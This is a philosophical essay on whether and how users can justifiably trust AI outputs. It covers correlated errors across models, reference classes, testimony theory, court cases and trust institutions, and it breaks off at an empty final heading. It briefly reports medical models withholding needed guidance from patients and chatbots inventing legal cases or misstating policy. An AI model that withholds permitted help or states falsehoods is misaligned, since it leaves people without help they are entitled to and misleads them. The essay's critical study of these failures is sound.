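The pharmacist can look for interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The developer of an AI system makes money from it, so the developer's own test results deserve similar caution. This may not help her choose between two systems, since both developers want to sell theirs.

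Finally, the novice can look at track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. He argues that even when she can't judge an expert's answer at the time, she can sometimes check it easily later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether the sun would be eclipsed over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioners can tell whether a repair worked. AI is well suited to this kind of test because one system can answer thousands of questions in a day and build up a longer record than a doctor could in years.

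### When several systems agree

Two doctors who examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis are more convincing than one. Goldman contrasts them with a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement gives us no more reason to believe a claim than the guru's word alone, however reliable he is and however many followers he has.

A second AI system's agreement is weaker evidence when that system tends to repeat the first's mistakes. Suppose an AI system calls a pair of drugs safe in 90 percent of cases where they are safe and 10 percent of cases where they are not. When it answers "safe", the odds that they are safe increase by a factor of nine. If a second system is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, its agreement multiplies the odds by nine again, for a combined factor of 81. If the second system instead agrees with the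 first 90 percent of the time when the first is right and 45 percent of the time when it is wrong, its agreement only doubles the odds, for a combined factor of 18. If it agrees equally often in both cases, its agreement doesn't change the odds, and it is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector".

AI models' errors are far from independent. Kim and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some questions probably have one especially tempting wrong answer,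 which would account for part of the overlap, but shared errors make counting models' votes less reliable whatever their cause.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of models is really worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* models have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

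*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94 percent.

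The panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9 percent. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong together, but this panel was on the other 29. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included items that people disagreed about, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

The pattern is similar in law, where questions usually have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but wrong answers often outvoted the correct one.

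An obvious remedy is to get the second opinion from a different developer's model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this helps less than one would hope. If two systems wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

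If two systems each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7 percent will. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from fifteen models, and read each model's verdicts from its internal states in two ways. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A pharmacist who wants a second opinion should therefore care at least as much about how accurate the second system is as about who made it.

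Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks each system separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both systems answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But the test misses the error if both systems say that 61 is larger and not smaller, because their answers are as consistent as those of two systems that are right.

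### A good record on which questions?

Suppose testers ask a system 1,000 questions about drug combinations, 900 about common ones and 100 about rare ones. It gets 98 percent of the common questions right and 60 percent of the rare ones, for an overall score of 94.2 percent. A pharmacist who asks about rare combinations and relies on that score will expect about six wrong answers in a hundred, when she should expect forty. The score also depends on the mix of questions. At a specialist hospital where half the questions concern rare combinations, the same system would be right only 79 percent of the time.

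Overall scores can even lead her to the wrong system:

| System | Common questions right, out of 900 | Rare questions right, out of 100 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 882 | 60 | 94.2% |
| Second | 855 | 80 | 93.5% |

The first system has the better overall score, but the second makes half as many errors on rare combinations.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Buijsman raises it for testimony from machine-learning algorithms, asking how wide a range of cases their reliability should be measured over. A narrower range is more relevant to the pharmacist's question but contains less evidence. The system got 60 of 100 questions about rare combinations right, so its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 69 percent. If only four of those questions were about newborns, she knows almost nothing about its accuracy for newborns. The narrowest range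 contains only her own question, which the system gets either right or wrong.

A sensible compromise is to keep separate records for kinds of question on which accuracy differs sharply, provided the user can tell which kind she is asking. This is difficult with AI systems because their abilities are uneven. Karnatak and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", where a model does impressively on one task and fails unexpectedly on a similar one, and users may not notice when they have crossed it. The pharmacist can recognize a rare drug combination, but the system's weak spots may not match any category she would think of.

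A system may also be reliable in one place and not another. Durán's evidence is Watson for Oncology, which IBM promoted as a more accurate alternative to human oncologists. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgment. This evidence is imperfect because doctors in different countries may disagree without either being wrong, and reporters found that many claims for Watson's abilities were exaggerated to begin with.

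A system's purpose limits which tasks it can fairly be judged on. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets obligations that come from its function. According to Choi's summary in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, a system is trustworthy at a task if and only if it is obliged to do the task and has a strong enough disposition to do it. The obligation can come from what its makers designed it to do, or from its "etiological" function, roughly the useful effect that explains why systems like it still exist. On this account, a drug-interaction checker that misses interactions is untrustworthy at its task, but one that writes bad poetry is not failing an obligation, because writing poetry is not part of its function.

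Simion and Kelp use the account to explain why policymakers want AI systems to be safe, just and explainable as well as accurate. The account is less helpful for choosing a reference class. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot intend it to answer questions about almost anything, so its function hardly narrows the class. Even a dedicated drug interaction checker is meant to cover both common and rare combinations, and the pharmacist still needs separate scores for them.

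Model updates can also make a system's past record a weaker guide to its future performance. Goldman's coffee drinker could expect another good cup only if the machine stayed the same, but AI vendors can replace a model overnight. The new version may be better on average but worse on rare combinations, and users cannot tell from the old record whether this has happened. Ferrario and colleagues say that researchers know little about whether a human-AI team's performance survives updates. Their indicators of reliability include version records and notices telling users what has changed.

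Repeating the old tests on the new version would restore much of the record, if the new version had not learned the answers in training. But a quick repeat is weak evidence, because a version that answers fifty rare questions in a row correctly could still have a true error rate of nearly 6 percent. Relying on any such record also means assuming that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

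### Reliability the user cannot see

Two pharmacies might use AI systems with identical screens, one right 99 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Neither pharmacist knows anything about her system's record, and both believe whatever they read. According to process reliabilism, the first pharmacist's beliefs are justified and the second's presumably are not, though neither could tell which system she had. Critics of reliabilism would say the first pharmacist is merely lucky. Her trust also fails the causal test of warranted trust, since she would have trusted the worse system just as much.

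In Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), a good informant must be right and must also have some detectable property that shows an inquirer he is likely to be right. Even a highly reliable system would be a poor informant if it had no such property. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people with a stake in a system have a duty to assess its trustworthiness rather than assume its results are correct, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences.

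Karnatak and colleagues build on Craig's idea. They argue that a person's reliance on an AI system's output is warranted only if three conditions hold in addition to accuracy.

The first is humility, which means the system makes its limits clear when someone is deciding whether to rely on it. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. An accurate warning at either point might have stopped them.

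The second condition is access, which means that users must be able to inspect the basis for an answer and challenge it. Karnatak and colleagues cite a test in which three legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly discover that a case does not exist, but she has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the claim.

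The third is resistance to epistemic injustice, meaning the system does not discount what people know or need because of who they are. In IatroBench, a 2026 medical benchmark, five models gave fuller guidance when a question appeared to come from a physician than when it appeared to come from a patient, although the clinical facts were the same. Physicians judged many of the responses harmful for withholding necessary help. An AI judge found no such harm in 73 percent of the responses a physician had rated harmful.

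The first two conditions clearly help users detect reliability, but it is less clear that the third is always necessary. A physician who receives a complete and correct answer seems entitled to rely on it, even if a patient would have received a worse one. But the IatroBench results show that the reference class should take into account who is asking, because a record built from physicians' questions may not hold for patients. Karnatak and colleagues also do not say how much humility or access is enough.

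Users may misread the signals too. An AI system for searching World Bank reports declined to answer 40 to 70 percent of questions when it had only about 50 reports, and users concluded that it was not very capable. Once it had more than 4,000 reports and declined fewer than 10 percent of questions, they began to take a refusal as a sign that evidence was lacking.

Externalists, who hold that facts a person is unaware of can help justify her beliefs, think that critics of reliabilism ask for too much. If the pharmacist needs evidence that the system is reliable, she presumably also needs evidence that this evidence is reliable, and so on without end. People trust their own eyesight without having tested it. The humility condition faces the same regress, because a system's warnings help only if they are reliable. Karnatak and colleagues recognize this danger and use the term "misinformed deference"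 for cases where users pay careful attention to misleading signals.

This reply may answer the charge that the first pharmacist's beliefs are unjustified, but it does not help anyone decide which system to use. Neither pharmacist can follow the advice to "rely on the reliable one." Durán and Formanek's amendment is more practical because it requires reasons for trusting the testing methods. Researchers can supply those reasons, but the pharmacist then has to take the researchers' word.

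*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) applies reliabilism to the user's judgment of the system. A user's degree of confidence that a system is trustworthy is justified if she reached it by a reliable method of assessment, one that tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. Ferrario also treats trustworthiness as relative to a time, so confidence that was justified last year may not be justified after an update. On this account, the pharmacist who believes whatever is on her screen is not justified in her confidence, even though her system is excellent, because she would have judged the worse one equally trustworthy. She would have a much better method if she had looked up separate scores for rare combinations and checked that they applied to the current version.

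Her method of assessing the model would have to work, but she would not have to understand the model or prove that the method works. The critics' complaint therefore applies again, this time to her method, because she may have no idea whether she is any good at judging AI systems. Researchers could find out by comparing many users' judgments with how the systems later performed, but only on questions whose answers eventually become known.

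## The case for trusting only claims that someone answers for

If a colleague wrongly tells the pharmacist that two drugs are safe together, she can reproach him, demand his reasons and warn other people about him. If she relies on an AI system because of its test score and it is wrong, she has nobody to reproach. Some philosophers think this difference matters even before anything goes wrong, because part of what entitles her to believe the colleague is that he has made himself answerable for what he said. If they are right, accuracy alone cannot entitle her to trust an AI system's output the way she trusts a colleague's word.

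### Giving one's word

On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells someone something guarantees that it is true, and the guarantee is itself a reason to believe it. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguished believing a speaker from believing a statement. A pharmacist, for example, could believe her colleague's statement because it fits what she knows about the drugs, but to believe the colleague, she must accept his assurance. On Moran's account, that assurance gives her a reason to believe the claim because he openly takes responsibility for its truth.

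Such a reason differs from ordinary evidence because nobody can give an assurance by accident. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, is evidence that someone was there whether or not she meant to leave it. Edward Hinchman, another defender of the view, makes intention part of his definition of telling. The speaker must intend the hearer to gain a reason to believe the claim, to recognize that intention, and to gain the reason by recognizing it. The hearer must also recognize all this.

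Defenders of the view point to how people respond to challenges. In an example from Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony*, Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. When Macy questions this, the friend can say that Frost told him and leave Frost to defend the claim. If the friend had worked it out from evidence, he would have to defend it himself.

It is less obvious why Frost's responsibility should make his claim more likely to be true, since liars and careless people give guarantees too. Nickel describes one answer, which is that speakers take more care over a claim when they know they may have to defend it, and hearers know this. This is plausible, but if answerability is valuable because it makes speakers more reliable, a hearer could simply assess their reliability instead.

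Another answer is that a speaker can take responsibility for meeting the hearer's standards as well as his own. Nickel imagines that Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are safe, and a device that reads Serena's brain waves tells him she believes they are. If Henrik has just had food poisoning, her standard may be too low for him. If Serena knows this and still assures him that the food is safe, she is vouching for it by his standard. But AI systems can also adjust an answer to what a user tells them about herself, without taking responsibility. The adjustment helps the hearer, and responsibility gives a person a motive to make it.

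In Lackey's main objection, Evelyn overhears a man tell his friend that the ice cream shop is open. He has assured her of nothing, but she knows as much about him as the friend does and seems just as justified in believing him. The friend's belief is no more likely to be true than hers, even if only the friend is entitled to complain when the shop turns out to be closed. A separate problem is that Hinchman's definition of telling implies that nobody can tell a three-year-old anything, since most children cannot recognize intentions about other people's intentions until they are five or six.

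These objections count against the idea that an assurance justifies belief by itself, but not against the more modest idea that people's testimony is better because they have to answer for it.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend this line of thought to machines. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to make a claim is to take on commitments. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and to denying that it is aluminium, and other people can hold her to both. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

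1. To assert something is to act, and only someone whom others can hold responsible for the act can perform it.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. Therefore machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that nobody has asserted is not, in itself, a reason to believe anything.
5. Therefore a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

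Brandom supports the first premise with a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child does not then grab a favourite toy and run, so it seems he has not grasped what he said. This is good evidence that understanding a claim involves knowing what to do about it, but weaker evidence about responsibility. A four-year-old who tells a visitor that her grandmother is asleep upstairs understands what she is saying well enough, and the visitor learns something, though hardly anyone would hold the girl to account if she were wrong. So either answerability comes in degrees or testimony requires little of it.

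Sparrow and Flenady apply the same test to ChatGPT. They grant that it can report that red things are coloured, but say that it cannot stop when a light turns red, or be responsible for failing to. Their claim that it cannot stop is weak, because driverless cars do stop at red lights, and whether an AI system can act on its words depends largely on what engineers connect it to. Their claim about responsibility depends on premise two.

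Most writers on the ethics of AI accept that premise. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by arguing that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine her feeling remorse and suffering punishment, and that we recognize remorse in faces and voices. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this defence is controversial, but say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would serve their argument equally well.

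Companies are an awkward case for the defence because people hold them responsible even though they have no faces. But a company has money to lose and employs people who can feel ashamed. When an AI system makes false claims, its developers can retrain or withdraw it. This may reduce errors much as blame does, but it is the developers who respond to the complaint. The premise therefore looks right for present systems.

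Premise four is the most doubtful. Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He thinks the parrot has no concept of red and asserts nothing, but he accepts that a listener may infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together, as they would with a photocell. So an output that nobody has asserted can be a reason for belief if the listener knows the source's record. Sparrow and Flenady reply that whoever relied on the record is then responsible for the belief. This is true, but it makes the conclusion much less demanding, because the person who accepts responsibility could be the pharmacist herself, and accepting it might mean only making up her own mind about the system.

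Sparrow and Flenady think hardly anyone notices the gap because someone else has usually vouched for a machine before its users see it. People believe they are relying on the machine when they are relying on its designer, its manufacturer or a regulator. The person who vouches for it needs the right qualifications and position, and in most cases some way of telling whether the machine works. She does not always need to be able to explain it. It may be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time and that her peers respect her judgment. This is close to Durán and Formanek's position that a researcher must have reasons for calling a method reliable. Sparrow and Flenady add that she remains answerable afterwards. If someone disputes the output, "the machine said so" may excuse her, but it does not justify the claim.

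They also worry about people being held responsible for claims they never agreed to vouch for. An organization may name an employee as responsible for a machine's outputs even though she has no idea how it reached them. In war, soldiers might routinely attack targets from a list that an AI system drew up. Although a human carries out every attack, there may be no one who can vouch for the claim that each target was legitimate.

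### Imitations of testimony

Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion leaves it unclear what people are doing when they ask a chatbot a question and believe the reply. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, argues that they are responding to an imitation. Siri and ChatGPT have the effect their makers want because they mimic a deliberate act of communication, but no such act takes place. Fricker had earlier said the same of recorded announcements at railway stations. Yet, as Freiman (2024) reports in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, she held that a hearer who discovers that an automatic device is speaking does not lose her grounds for belief as a result. A passenger's confidence presumably rests on the railway company, which knows its own timetable. So "fake" describes what kind of thing the announcement is, and somebody still has to find out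 whether it is accurate.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless. He reviews three standard arguments. The first is that words refer through a chain of earlier uses, which a chatbot does not continue in the right way. The second is that meaning requires an intention to communicate. The third is that a speaker must be following conventions, which requires being able to do otherwise. Mallory does not commit to any one of these arguments, and he allows that future systems might escape them all.

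But someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and is told "Ouagadougou" learns something. Mallory explains this as make-believe. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience treats it as a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. In the same way, users treat a string of text as if someone had said it. Make-believe of this kind can teach people about the real world. A person who imagines Italy as a boot can learn that the town of Crotone is on the arch. Mallory thinks that users of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, were probably playing along rather than deluded, including the secretary who asked its inventor to leave the room while she talked to it.

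This may well describe how people use chatbots, but it gives them no way to decide which answers to believe outside the game, since an invented capital city would fit the game as well as the real one. Mallory leaves that question to other work, and compares chatbots with scientific instruments, which people can learn from once they know how the instruments behave.

The blogger TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, is more concerned with what a community loses when people paste AI text into its discussions. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind most chatbots.) People who make claims in public stake some of their reputation on them, and others keep track of who was right about what. Readers can also question the writer and trace a claim back to its origin. Suppose David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her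 a cheat. If both are repeating what Eve told them, David has only one witness, and he can find this out by asking them where they heard it. With pasted AI text, there may be no one who can say where a claim came from.

TsviBT argues that people who post AI-written text containing something surprising either have not investigated it, and so do not know enough to post it, or have investigated it, and so could write something better themselves. One commenter on the essay imagined two posts that turn out to be AI output. A 2,000-digit number that anyone can confirm is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture would lose none of its value, while a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses would become worthless. Having someone answer for a claim therefore matters most when readers cannot check it themselves. Another commenter observed that a person who hires a human ghostwriter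 and barely reads the result does much the same wrong, which places the fault with the person who publishes. TsviBT partly agrees, since the essay's objection would stand even if AI systems had minds.

In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2024) describes a deeper problem for science. Scientists on large projects depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Philosophers of science largely agree that this requires trust and not just reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Many scientists now depend in a similar way on opaque AI applications, which are not agents. Either these scientists' results are less secure than they seem, or the accepted account of scientific trust is wrong.

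Computational reliabilists would choose the second option and look for indicators that the application is reliable. Their case is reasonable, since one reason to want accountable colleagues is that people sometimes fake data to advance their careers, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins has no such motive. But the people who built and tested the program do have careers to advance, so the scientists still need to trust somebody.

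### Learning from words

Moran and Hinchman locate the value of testimony in the relation between speaker and hearer, while Lackey locates it in the statement. She told Richard Marshall in *on testimony* that, strictly speaking, "we learn from one another's words" and not from one another's states of knowing.

Lackey's best-known case is a schoolteacher who is a devout creationist. The teacher does not believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, so she does not know it. But she researches evolutionary theory carefully for her biology lessons and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her, and Lackey argues that they now know something their teacher does not.

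Another of Lackey's examples, described on the blog *sotto voce*, avoids the objection that the pupils really learn from the textbook's authors, whose knowledge the teacher merely passes on. Whenever Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but reports a deer. Her neighbour Henry, who has good evidence that her reports are accurate, asks what she saw on the trail. Lackey thinks he can learn from her that there was a deer, though nobody in the story knew it before he did.

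If Lackey is right, an AI system's lack of beliefs does not prevent people from learning from it. But her cases do not show that testimony can work without someone answerable for it, because the school can discipline the teacher and Henry can complain to Bertha. Sylvia Plath's diaries, which Freiman takes from Lackey, are a better example. They were published after Plath's death, so she cannot answer for anything in them, but readers can still learn about her life. Lackey would not call a machine's output testimony, since she holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons. She also requires hearers to have positive reasons for belief, which a user who knows nothing about an AI system's record would lack.

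Freiman accepts that machines do not give testimony in the ordinary sense and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the user infer one. An AI system must have generated it and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other human directly involved. Receiving it must feel similar to receiving testimony from a person. These conditions exclude a railway recording, which no AI generated, and a brother's text message that a phone reads aloud. Freiman would trace responsibility for the output to the people and institutions behind the system, but leaves open how to divide it among them.

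The conditions are more useful for classifying outputs than for deciding when to believe them. Under Freiman's formal definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. The definition does not mention reliability, so a lucky guess from a terrible system would count as knowledge. In a Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that a new category does little to settle how much to rely on such outputs, and that this one leaves out interesting cases. For example, a student generates several AI essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the best one. Her professor sees that it is fraudulent but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony.

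Bell suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without granting that they have minds, just as scientists reason about one thing by studying another that resembles it. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, he allows a conclusion about people to be applied to an AI system provided that the two have similar observable features, those features are what makes the conclusion true of people, and no known difference between them makes it false of the system. For instance, a good track record makes a human expert worth relying on because it indicates that she is likely to be right, and a system's record can indicate the same.

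Bell also notes that AI systems, unlike people, do not suffer the consequences of their mistakes and are not suitable targets for resentment. He thinks these differences do not affect which of two systems to rely on, and that seems right if both have recent records on similar questions. The differences may matter more when someone uses a record to predict future performance. A doctor's record is good partly because she fears harming patients and losing her licence, and she will probably still have those fears next year. An AI system's record has other causes, so the pharmacist needs some other reason to expect it to stay good.

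### Treating the output as an instrument reading

If an AI system is not a testifier, the obvious alternative is that it is an instrument, like a clock or a thermometer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that people can use it either way, depending on whether they take its output at face value. His example is a clock that he keeps ten minutes fast to avoid being late. When it reads 1:55, he knows that the time is 1:45. The clock is useful because it is always wrong by the same amount. He could not tell the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. So a person who uses an instrument needs it to be stable and needs a reliable way to interpret it.

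Iizuka uses ChatGPT this way to translate philosophy into Japanese. It often translated "defeat", a technical term in the theory of knowledge, with a word for losing a lawsuit. Once he noticed the pattern, he could correct it each time. Users can also test a chatbot by asking it the same question in many ways, which would be rude to do to a person, and millions of users can share what they find.

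A user who takes outputs at face value can still be selective about which to accept. Suppose a system's statements are true with probability *a*, and the user correctly judges a statement true or false with probability *b*, accepting only those she judges true. The probability that a statement she accepts really is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the system is right 60 percent of the time and she judges correctly 90 percent of the time, about 93 percent of what she accepts will be true. If her judgment is no better than a coin toss, the figure is 60 percent, the same as if she had accepted everything. Iizuka does not claim that users judge as well as the one in his example. He points out that nobody knows whether people can detect AI errors the way they detect human ones.

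If the pharmacist treated the output as a reading, she would have to defend her own interpretation of it. She could not pass a challenge on to the system, as Frost's friend passed Macy's challenge to Frost. She would also have no reason to ask the system whether it was sure, as one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did, unless she had evidence that its replies to that question were accurate. An update would matter a great deal even if it made the system more accurate on average, because her corrections for the old version might be wrong for the new one. Iizuka's method suits translation, where the user knows both languages and can see the errors, but it is much less useful for a drug interaction the pharmacist has never heard of, because she could not notice a pattern in the mistakes.

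### Answering in court

Courts have had to decide who answers for AI output while philosophers still disagree about what it is. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him.

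In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the website against another.

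Nobody at Air Canada had made the false claim or agreed to vouch for it, so the tribunal imposed responsibility on the airline, whereas Sparrow and Flenady would look for someone to accept it. The result seems fair, because the airline wrote the policy and could easily have tested the chatbot's answers against it. The developer of a general-purpose system has no comparable reference covering every question users might ask. The decision does not bind other courts, and although it compensated Moffatt, the claim he had believed was still false. For a customer at risk of a dangerous drug interaction, avoiding the harm may matter more than collecting damages.

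Courts hold lawyers to a stricter standard. Under the American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In *Mata*, the lawyer who used ChatGPT for research was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He found nothing improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

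The penalties have not stopped the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions involving material that AI invented, had recorded more than 500 decisions by November 2025. Several new ones were arriving each day, so the total is surely much higher now. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers enough, and removed three lawyers from a case. But the count is poor evidence that penalties fail to deter, because many more people were using AI, opponents had learned to look for invented cases, and many of the people in the database were representing themselves and had no licence to lose. Nobody knows how many lawyers checked their citations because they feared a fine.

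Invented citations are an easy test for answerability because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, so the threat of a penalty gives her a reason to check. Suppose a hospital requires a pharmacist's signature on every AI summary of drug trials, and one summary in ten is wrong. If she can spot eight out of ten bad summaries and rejects no good ones, she will sign 92 out of every 100, and only two of those will be wrong. If she cannot tell good summaries from bad, about a tenth of those she signs will be wrong however severe the penalty, even if fear makes her sign fewer.

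The two pharmacists' signatures look the same to the patient. Either one gives him someone to blame, but only the first pharmacist's gives him more reason to believe the summary. The second pharmacist is also in the position that Sparrow and Flenady consider unjust, because she must answer for claims she could not have judged. The developer is more likely than she is to know how often its system gets summaries wrong, and can do more about it. Making the developer liable would therefore probably improve accuracy more than making her liable, though the developer might respond by refusing to let the system summarize drug trials at all. Liability is also only one part of a wider system for judging sources.

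## The case for building institutions that vouch for AI systems

A customer collecting a prescription seldom checks what the pharmacist tells him, and he doesn't know how often she is right. He relies on the board that licensed her and on the courts that would hear his complaint if she gave him the wrong pills. On a fourth view of what could warrant trust in AI, people should come to rely on AI systems in much the same way. A pharmacist using an AI system would not have to test each answer, study the system's record or find someone to answer for it. Other people would do most of that work and give her the results in a form she could use. To do so, they would build trust infrastructure, meaning the audits, certificates, records, identity systems and liability rules that let strangers judge a source.

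### Why experts need trust too

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that nobody can avoid relying on other people's evidence. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needed its carburetor rebuilt, though he had no evidence for either. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He concluded that a layman can reasonably believe a claim if he has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. The layman's reasons are about the expert, such as that she has done the necessary research, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. One person can vouch for another who vouches for a third, but somebody at the end of the chain must have evidence that the claim is true.

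Experts, like laymen, have to trust other people for most of what they use. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data took about 100 person-years, and the physicists then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 traces of short-lived "charmed" particles. Many of them did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it and no single member does.

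A patient who doubts his doctor can ask other doctors about her, but Hardwig pointed out that the patient is then relying on even more experts. The same is true of a pharmacist who consults an auditor about an AI system. Hardwig still thought laymen could refuse to defer to an expert when they had reason to suspect her motives. He thought such suspicions should matter more to laymen than to the expert's peers, who can test her arguments directly.

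### What makes deference reasonable

Deferring to experts would be foolish if anyone could pass for one. A licence or a degree helps because somebody examined the holder before strangers had to depend on her. Peer review exposes her work to people who can find its faults, and people who have never met her can learn from her reputation how she has behaved. Penalties give even a selfish expert a reason to take care.

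Rolin's *Trust in Science* contrasts this reliance on incentives with Hardwig's later answer that trust in a scientist rests on her character. She must be honest, competent and conscientious, and she must know her limits. Hardwig also held that no institution is "people-proof". Incentives can replace character only if the scientific community reliably detects and punishes bad work. Karen Frost-Arnold, whose objections Rolin reports, doubts that it does either. Reviewers judge whether a paper is original and well argued, but they do not audit every stage of the research. Editors and universities can often impose only local discipline. Closer monitoring might backfire, because some scientists take it as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations.

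Rolin concludes that evidence about character and evidence about institutions can support each other. Susann Wagenknecht studied research groups and found that scientists rarely relied on trust in a colleague alone. They also relied on the institutions of science, and they questioned colleagues until they understood at least part of the evidence. The pharmacist has little idea what would count as evidence of an AI system's good character, and so would have to rely on institutions more than scientists do.

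Institutions could do some of this vetting without the user noticing. Kappel (2014) argues in *Believing on Trust* that a person can gain knowledge by trusting a source if the source is trustworthy and her trust is "discriminating", meaning that it tends to pick out trustworthy sources. She must also stop trusting a source when she meets strong evidence against it. But she does not have to select the sources herself, or even know that anyone is doing so. In the earlier example, two pharmacists saw identical screens from systems with very different error rates. If a regulator had kept the worse system off the market, a pharmacist who believed whatever system was on sale would no longer have true beliefs by luck.

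The regulator would have to assess more than the model. Wilholt, in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, argues that a research group's trustworthiness depends on more than the trustworthiness of its individual members, so anyone assessing research must also assess the group. An AI system's answers similarly depend on the company that runs it and whoever supplies its data.

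### A plan for AI systems

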